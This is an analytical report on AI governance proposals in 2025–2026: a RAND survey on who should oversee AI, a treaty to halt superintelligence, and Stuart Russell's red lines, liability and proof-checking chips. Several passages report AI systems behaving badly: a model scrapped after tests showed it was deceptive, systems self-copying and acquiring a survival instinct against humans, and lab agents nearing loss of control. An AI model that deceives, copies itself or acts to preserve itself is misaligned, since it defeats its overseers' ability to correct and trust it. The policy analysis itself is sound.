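Rules also need public support. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a March and April 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults on oversight of AI. The researchers work at RAND, a policy research organisation, and used its survey panel, weighted to match the national population.

When asked how important it was for a responsible body to monitor AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities, 78% of respondents gave a score of at least six out of ten, and 48% gave ten. For the importance of American leadership in AI, 72% gave at least six out of ten, and the same share gave at least six for their concern about Chinese leadership.

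The survey then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, and the most popular answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose a type of organisation, more than half picked a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. Sargent and colleagues conclude that Americans see AI as a contest between nations but would still trust shared institutions to govern it.

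A statistical model gives some support for this. For each extra point respondents gave to the importance of monitoring, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23%, while their odds of choosing private firms fell by about 9%. Each extra point of concern about China raised the odds of choosing the American government by about 14% but had no clear effect on the odds of choosing a multinational partnership.

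The paper's weakest point is that it treats "none of the above" as having no opinion. People who distrust every institution on the list would give the same answer. So would people who favour a nonprofit, which the question about monitoring had suggested as a possible overseer but the later list left out. Operating an AI system also differs from overseeing it, and the survey had no way to record the view that a company should run a model and the government should inspect it.

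Later research supports the general finding. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed several countries and found that citizens generally prefer international to national approaches, and public governance to self-regulation by companies. Support may weaken when people consider the drawbacks. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports on a poll of 2,036 people for Fathom, which tested principles against drawbacks such as higher costs for taxpayers. The pollsters say that child safety, corporate accountability and verifiable standards remained priorities despite these drawbacks. Sargent and colleagues did not ask what people would give up for oversight, so their 78% figure is best read as support for oversight in principle.

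### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The most drastic proposal among these papers comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose leaders have long argued that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty that countries could use to stop anyone from building such a system, possibly for decades.

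The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. Its main limit is on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The agreement would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. Training below 10^22 FLOP would be unrestricted. The ban would have covered models already public in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, though people could keep using existing models.

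To enforce the limit, inspectors would need to know where the world's AI chips are. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Countries could answer violations with sanctions and, if those failed, take other steps to disrupt the project.

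The agreement would also ban some AI research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They support the ban because better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could train it without oversight. A limit on chips alone would therefore fail unless governments kept lowering it until it covered home computers.

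Scher and colleagues answer several objections. One is that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. They reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few company executives would concentrate power far more. Another objection is that it would be better to wait and pause later. They reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that chips will be harder to find once they have spread. The second reply is stronger, because the first depends on superintelligence being both near and controllable by its owners, while the paper's main argument is that nobody could control it.

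The case for such a sacrifice rests on the risk of extinction, which the paper discusses only briefly. It argues that even a 10% chance would be unacceptable. In a 2023 survey it cites, 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more, so most put it lower. A smaller risk could still justify strict rules, but a research ban that might last decades needs a fuller defence than the paper gives.

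Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist and suggest starting with transparency measures between governments. They also warn that delay could make the plan unworkable, particularly if AI begins to automate AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported that their models do a growing share of that research. The draft treaty is in an appendix that is not included in the published proceedings.

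The association has not adopted this proposal. Many people who support the binding standards in its 2025 call to action would oppose a ban on research. The Future of Life Institute, which funds the association, does want superintelligence banned, so its position is easy to mistake for the association's. The RAND survey does not show public support for the treaty either, because RAND asked Americans who should run powerful AI systems, not whether anyone should build them.

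## The 2026 policy programme: red lines, liability and proof of safety

The association's own agenda for 2026 is milder than a treaty to halt superintelligence. Members heard it at a webinar in late January. The fullest account is a machine-written summary by Stellar Moments, which is more reliable for the topics it lists than for its exact wording. It describes five policy goals chosen by the Council and several ideas from Russell.

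| Item | What it would do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right to know | Tell people whether they are dealing with a machine or a person | Proposed; a working group exists |
| Privacy | Stop companies from sharing conversations with AI or training on them | Proposed |
| Autonomous weapons | Limit them, perhaps with a principle that binds members | Proposed |
| Behavioural red lines | Forbid defined acts and make developers prove compliance before release | Proposed |
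| Children | Keep AI systems from making children emotionally dependent | Proposed |
| Strict liability | Make developers pay for harm without proof of fault | Russell's own view |
| Checks in chips | Run only software that carries a proof of compliance | Russell's own view |
| Limit on extinction risk | Allow a chance of perhaps one in 100 million a year | Russell's own view |

By December 2026 the association did not appear to have adopted any of these as formal policy or to have published a draft. It also had not announced any success in its approaches to ISO and the United Nations. Liaison status with ISO would let its experts comment on draft technical standards, but not vote on them. UN accreditation would let it attend meetings and submit statements. Working with ISO may be the better use of a small organisation's time, because laws on AI often leave the details to technical standards.

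In New Delhi on 20 February, Russell called the association a "global, democratic, scientific and professional society" with several thousand members and nearly 200 affiliates, according to Digital Watch. A policy from a body that size would carry some weight, especially if the members had voted for it, but Stellar Moments mentions no vote.

### What people should know, and what companies should not keep

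The right to know covers both conversations with AI and decisions that AI helps to make about people. A company can tell people that they are talking to a machine by labelling the chat window, and the European Union's AI Act already contains a similar duty. Helen McElhinney's working group deals with decisions, which are harder to disclose. A refugee whose application for aid fails may never have talked to a machine, so the agency would need to record which software ranked the application and disclose it.

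The privacy goal could conflict with the association's red lines. A company barred from sharing conversations might be unable to warn anyone that a user is asking for help with a pathogen. A workable rule would need an exception for serious threats, and people who worry about surveillance would want a narrow one.

Governments have begun to treat such questions as matters of human rights. On 6 October 2026, the UN Human Rights Council adopted its first resolution on AI, without a vote, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*. The council's resolutions do not bind governments, so this one helps campaigners more than it constrains companies.

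Protecting children from emotional dependency is probably the easiest of the five goals for legislators to support, but it is hard to put into law. Hours of use are a poor measure of dependency, since a child might spend them on homework. A regulator could more easily forbid particular designs, such as a chatbot that claims to be sad when the child leaves. DarkBench, from the first conference, tests for roughly this kind of manipulation.

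### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The association has considered binding its members to a principle modelled on the American Medical Association's rule that doctors must not take part in executions. Members who accepted the principle would refuse certain weapons work even where it was legal.

The medical rule has not stopped American states from executing people, but it has some force because doctors care about their professional standing, and because the board that certifies anaesthetists has threatened to withdraw certification from any who take part. Programmers don't need the association's approval to work, so an engineer who disliked the principle could leave the association.

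In August 2026 the United Nations and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", PBS reported, though they did not ask for a blanket ban. In November, governments at the UN agreed to start developing international rules on such weapons.

Governments disagree about whether such rules should be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding ones. Campaigners want a binding agreement. In *Box IV* (2026), a March statement to a UN expert group, Stop Killer Robots objected to a phrase that separated the draft's requirements from states' legal obligations.

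Even a binding text might leave out much of what armies do with AI. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armed conflict, notes that since 2023 policymakers have paid increasing attention to military AI beyond autonomous weapons. When software only recommends targets, a person must still approve the attack, but may have only a few seconds to do so.

The association's principle for members could be useful while governments negotiate, because it needs no consent from Washington or Moscow.

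### Red lines and approval before release

A behavioural red line is a defined act that an AI system must never perform. The webinar's examples were copying itself, advising on biological weapons and impersonating a human. The September 2025 appeal at the United Nations had already made the phrase familiar. Space War reports that the appeal's creators meant internationally agreed bans on uses too dangerous under any circumstances, such as giving AI command of nuclear weapons. Many of those bans would restrict what people do with AI, while the association's examples restrict what the system itself does. The appeal's signatories asked for an international agreement by the end of 2026, a deadline governments are about to miss.

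Russell wants regulators to enforce red lines before release. A regulator would define the forbidden act and decide how often, if ever, society could tolerate it. Russell thought that impersonating a human once a month, for example, might be acceptable. The developer would then have to show that its system stays within the permitted rate, and could release the system only once the regulator accepted the evidence. Fines come after the harm, so they would be useless if the harm killed everyone.

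His precedents are buildings, which cannot open without an inspection, and aircraft engines. Stellar Moments reports him as saying that an engine must run continuously for 80,000 hours before certification. That figure cannot be right, because the test would take nine years. The American endurance test lasts 150 hours, and manufacturers rely on engineering analysis for much of the rest. The comparison still supports approval before use, but it also shows that certification depends heavily on understanding the machine.

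Tests can show that a model crosses a red line, but they can't show on their own that it never will. OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was deceptive, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. The tests caught the problem, but OpenAI set the standard and judged the result. Under Russell's scheme, a regulator would do both, and a model that passed the same tests would still need further evidence of safety.

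AI systems copying themselves may deserve particular attention, because a system that wanted to survive would have an obvious use for a second copy. In November 2026 Russell argued that AI systems are learning a survival instinct from people, which would give them a reason to act pre-emptively against humans if they faced a general threat (Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026)).

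Approval at release would also come too late to prevent accidents inside a laboratory. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic have "already crossed the line", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026). In *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), AI Safety Connect and two other groups urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The association hosted the New Delhi session with AI Safety Connect but did not issue the statement. If the Council takes up the same concern, its red lines will have to apply during development as well as at release.

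### One in 100 million

For human extinction, Russell suggested a limit of perhaps one in 100 million a year. That is roughly how often an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth. If the yearly risk stays constant, the risk over a century is

1 − (1 − 10^−8)^100 ≈ 10^−6,

or about one in a million. Russell contrasted his limit with a 20% chance of extinction. If that 20% refers to a century, it is 200,000 times too high. If it refers to a decade, it is two million times too high.

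Some researchers give estimates in this range. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, confirmed a figure above 10% (The News International, *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?*, 2026). Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts the risk over ten years at one in three (EconoTimes, *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*, 2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, says the risk is zero (Hindustan Times, *‘0 per cent chance’*, 2026).

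These estimates are personal judgements, and their wide spread suggests that the evidence is thin. But this hardly matters, because the limit is so strict. Even if an estimate of a 10% risk over a decade were 1,000 times too high, the true risk would still be 1,000 times the limit. Huang's estimate is low enough to meet the limit, but he would need to prove it.

Nobody could prove it by waiting. If the yearly chance of disaster is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* years safely is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the risk is no higher than *p*, an observer needs enough safe years to bring that chance down to 0.05, which gives

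*n* ≈ 3/*p*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If *p* is one in 100 million, the rule requires about 300 million years without a failure, roughly a thousand times as long as our species has existed.

Aircraft makers face a milder version of this problem. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Confirming that rate through test flights alone would take about three billion hours, so engineers instead measure how often each part fails and calculate the chance of several failing together. Three independent parts that each fail once in a thousand flights will all fail on the same flight about once in a billion flights. Copies of an AI model are not independent in this way, since a trick that fools one will probably fool the others. Russell therefore asks for mathematical guarantees.

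But a proof is only as good as its assumptions:

*total risk* ≤ *chance that the assumptions are wrong* + *chance of failure if they are right*.

A perfect proof reduces the second term to zero but leaves the first unchanged. To meet Russell's limit, a regulator would have to be more than 99.999999% sure that the proof described the real world, and people can rarely justify that much confidence in anything. The limit shows how far current practice is from what Russell considers acceptable, but a regulator could not apply it as a test.

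### From lawsuits to safety rules

Russell argued most strongly for liability, which he said economists at Berkeley regard as "probably the most powerful lever". Software companies have long used licences to avoid paying for harm. He cited a Microsoft licence that limits the company's liability to $5.

Strict liability would make an AI developer pay for harm even if nobody could show that it had been careless. Facing large and unpredictable claims, the developer would buy insurance. To judge how likely a claim was, the insurer would inspect the developer's work, and it would charge more for bad practice or refuse cover. The developer would then adopt safety measures to get affordable insurance, and no regulator would need to design them.

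Underwriters Laboratories is a good precedent. Early electrical wiring caused many fires, so insurers set up the laboratory to test products before they had to pay for more fires. Russell argues that this testing helped electricity spread because people could trust what they bought. Stellar Moments calls the laboratory a nonprofit, but its testing business is now a listed company. The arrangement worked because fires were common and each was fairly small, so insurers could learn from their losses.

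Russell uses the Boeing 737 Max to argue for liability, but the case is better evidence for independent approval. Two crashes killed 346 people and cost about $80 billion by his estimate, and Airbus took the lead in commercial aviation. That is a good answer to the claim that regulation can only harm an industry. However, Boeing was already liable for crashes when it designed the plane, and the threat of lawsuits did not stop it. The American regulator did certify the plane, although Russell says Boeing bypassed certification. But the regulator left much of the checking to Boeing's own staff and lacked a proper account of the software that later caused the crashes.

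Liability also fails for the largest harms. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and after human extinction there would be nobody to sue. Even for nuclear accidents, which are far smaller, the US government caps what operators must pay and makes them share the cost of a large claim. Insurance would work much better for fraud, defamation and faulty medical advice.

Part of this is already happening. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products sold from 9 December 2026, and does not require an injured person to prove fault. Companies can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, which may help developers who do not understand their own models. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI companies in the United States face new lawsuits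 over loss of control. If courts award damages, insurers will have some of the data they need.

### Chips that refuse unproven software

Neither lawsuits nor approval rules would stop someone who copies a dangerous program and releases it anonymously. Russell proposes enforcing the rules in hardware. Copying software costs nothing, but making advanced chips takes equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of thousands of engineers, so governments can find the manufacturers.

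A developer would write a program and a mathematical proof that it obeys a stated rule. The chip would check the proof before running the program, and would not run it if the proof was missing or wrong. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so the chip would need little extra computing power. George Necula and Peter Lee showed in the 1990s that this could work for small programs, using proofs that the programs would not interfere with other parts of a computer's memory.

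Russell says that the hardware and security experts he consulted are "reasonably optimistic". He also likes that the method needs no central authority to approve each program, because anyone can check a proof. But somebody must still decide which rule the chips enforce, and whoever controlled that decision would have a great deal of power over what the world's computers could do. Older chips would lack the check, and a country that makes its own chips could leave it out.

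The larger difficulty is the one that safety filters face with chatbots. Memory interference has an exact definition, and dangerous advice does not.

### Can anyone supply a proof?

Developers say they do not know how to meet any numerical limit on risk and argue that governments therefore should not impose one. Russell replies that this argument "wouldn't go down too well for nuclear power stations", medicines, buildings or aeroplanes. He imagines an airline that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. The birds sometimes eat people, and the company tells the regulator that it cannot promise anything because it does not know how birds work.

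He is right that ignorance is a poor excuse for selling a dangerous product, but the comparisons are less helpful for putting numbers on the risk. Regulators approve medicines that kill a few patients if they save many more, and doctors used some drugs for decades before anyone understood how they worked. Clinical trials make this possible because side effects appear in one patient at a time. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, told the New Delhi session that regulators decide how far apart aircraft must fly only after extensive testing, citing the A380's turbulent wake. Regulators can't yet do the same for loss of control over AI, because nobody knows what to measure.

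No current method could supply the proof Russell wants for a large language model. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, but each network had only about 300 artificial neurons. Russell speaks of models with 10 trillion adjustable numbers. The proof about safety filters at the 2026 conference avoided this problem because the filters treat the learning program as a black box and control only its actions.

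Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained network. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that a complete account of how a model works has proved difficult to produce. A partial account could still help people monitor a model. A monitor that catches most bad behaviour is valuable, but it falls far short of guaranteeing that the model is safe.

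Applied strictly, Russell's limit would ban the largest current models until someone found another way to build them, and he accepts this. At the webinar he suggested that training a giant black box may not be a feasible way to build AI, because it cannot support the guarantees people need. By the autumn, according to The Information, he was saying that aligning AI with human goals might be impossible.

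That fits with other positions Russell has taken in his own name. He signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence and endorsed a statement from the campaign group ControlAI that asks Canada to negotiate an international ban. The association has adopted neither position. It should say whether "proof" of safety means a mathematical guarantee or strong evidence, since no developer could provide a guarantee but most could try to provide strong evidence.

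### The cost of going first

The economic case against the programme is that it would delay useful products and protect the richest companies, which can best afford lawyers and testing. Delay can also harm people, such as patients who die waiting for a drug that AI could have helped to discover. Russell's limit on extinction risk leaves out these benefits. Leaving them out is defensible when the risk is extinction, but much less so when the risk is that a chatbot occasionally passes for human.

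Europe has had such arguments over its AI Act. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), published on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reports that EU governments gave final approval on 29 June 2026 to a package that simplifies the Act. Verfassungsblog calls the changes more cosmetic than real. Amnesty International and eight other groups had urged lawmakers to reject the package because it weakened the Act.

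Russell accuses technology companies of asking for regulation in public while their lobbyists try to "eviscerate" the Act. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Bridging the Atlantic* summarises an article that partly supports this claim. The article describes pressure against regulation from large technology companies and puts Amazon's yearly lobbying budget at €7 million. The companies did not get rid of the Act, but they gained time. The episode suggests that the association would struggle to defend a strict law even after winning one.

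The harder objection is that China might build the most powerful systems first if American companies must prove that their systems are safe and Chinese companies need not. Russell answers that China has "maybe the strictest AI regulation in the world". China does make companies register public chatbots and assess their security before launch, and its developers still compete, which shows that an AI industry can survive approval before release. But those rules are mainly about political content and social stability, so they are not evidence that the Chinese government would accept a limit on extinction risk.

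In New Delhi, Russell treated this as a reason for countries to act together. He separated the technical problem of building safe systems from the political problem of ensuring that "only those systems get built". Harms such as psychological damage to children and loss of human control cross borders, he said, so countries must prevent them from starting anywhere. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, told the same session that "occasionally we should actually pause" to test and audit systems. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that heads of leading AI companies had called for a slowdown but could not slow down alone. Governments face the same problem, and a national approval rule would do little to solve it unless the United States and China adopted similar rules.
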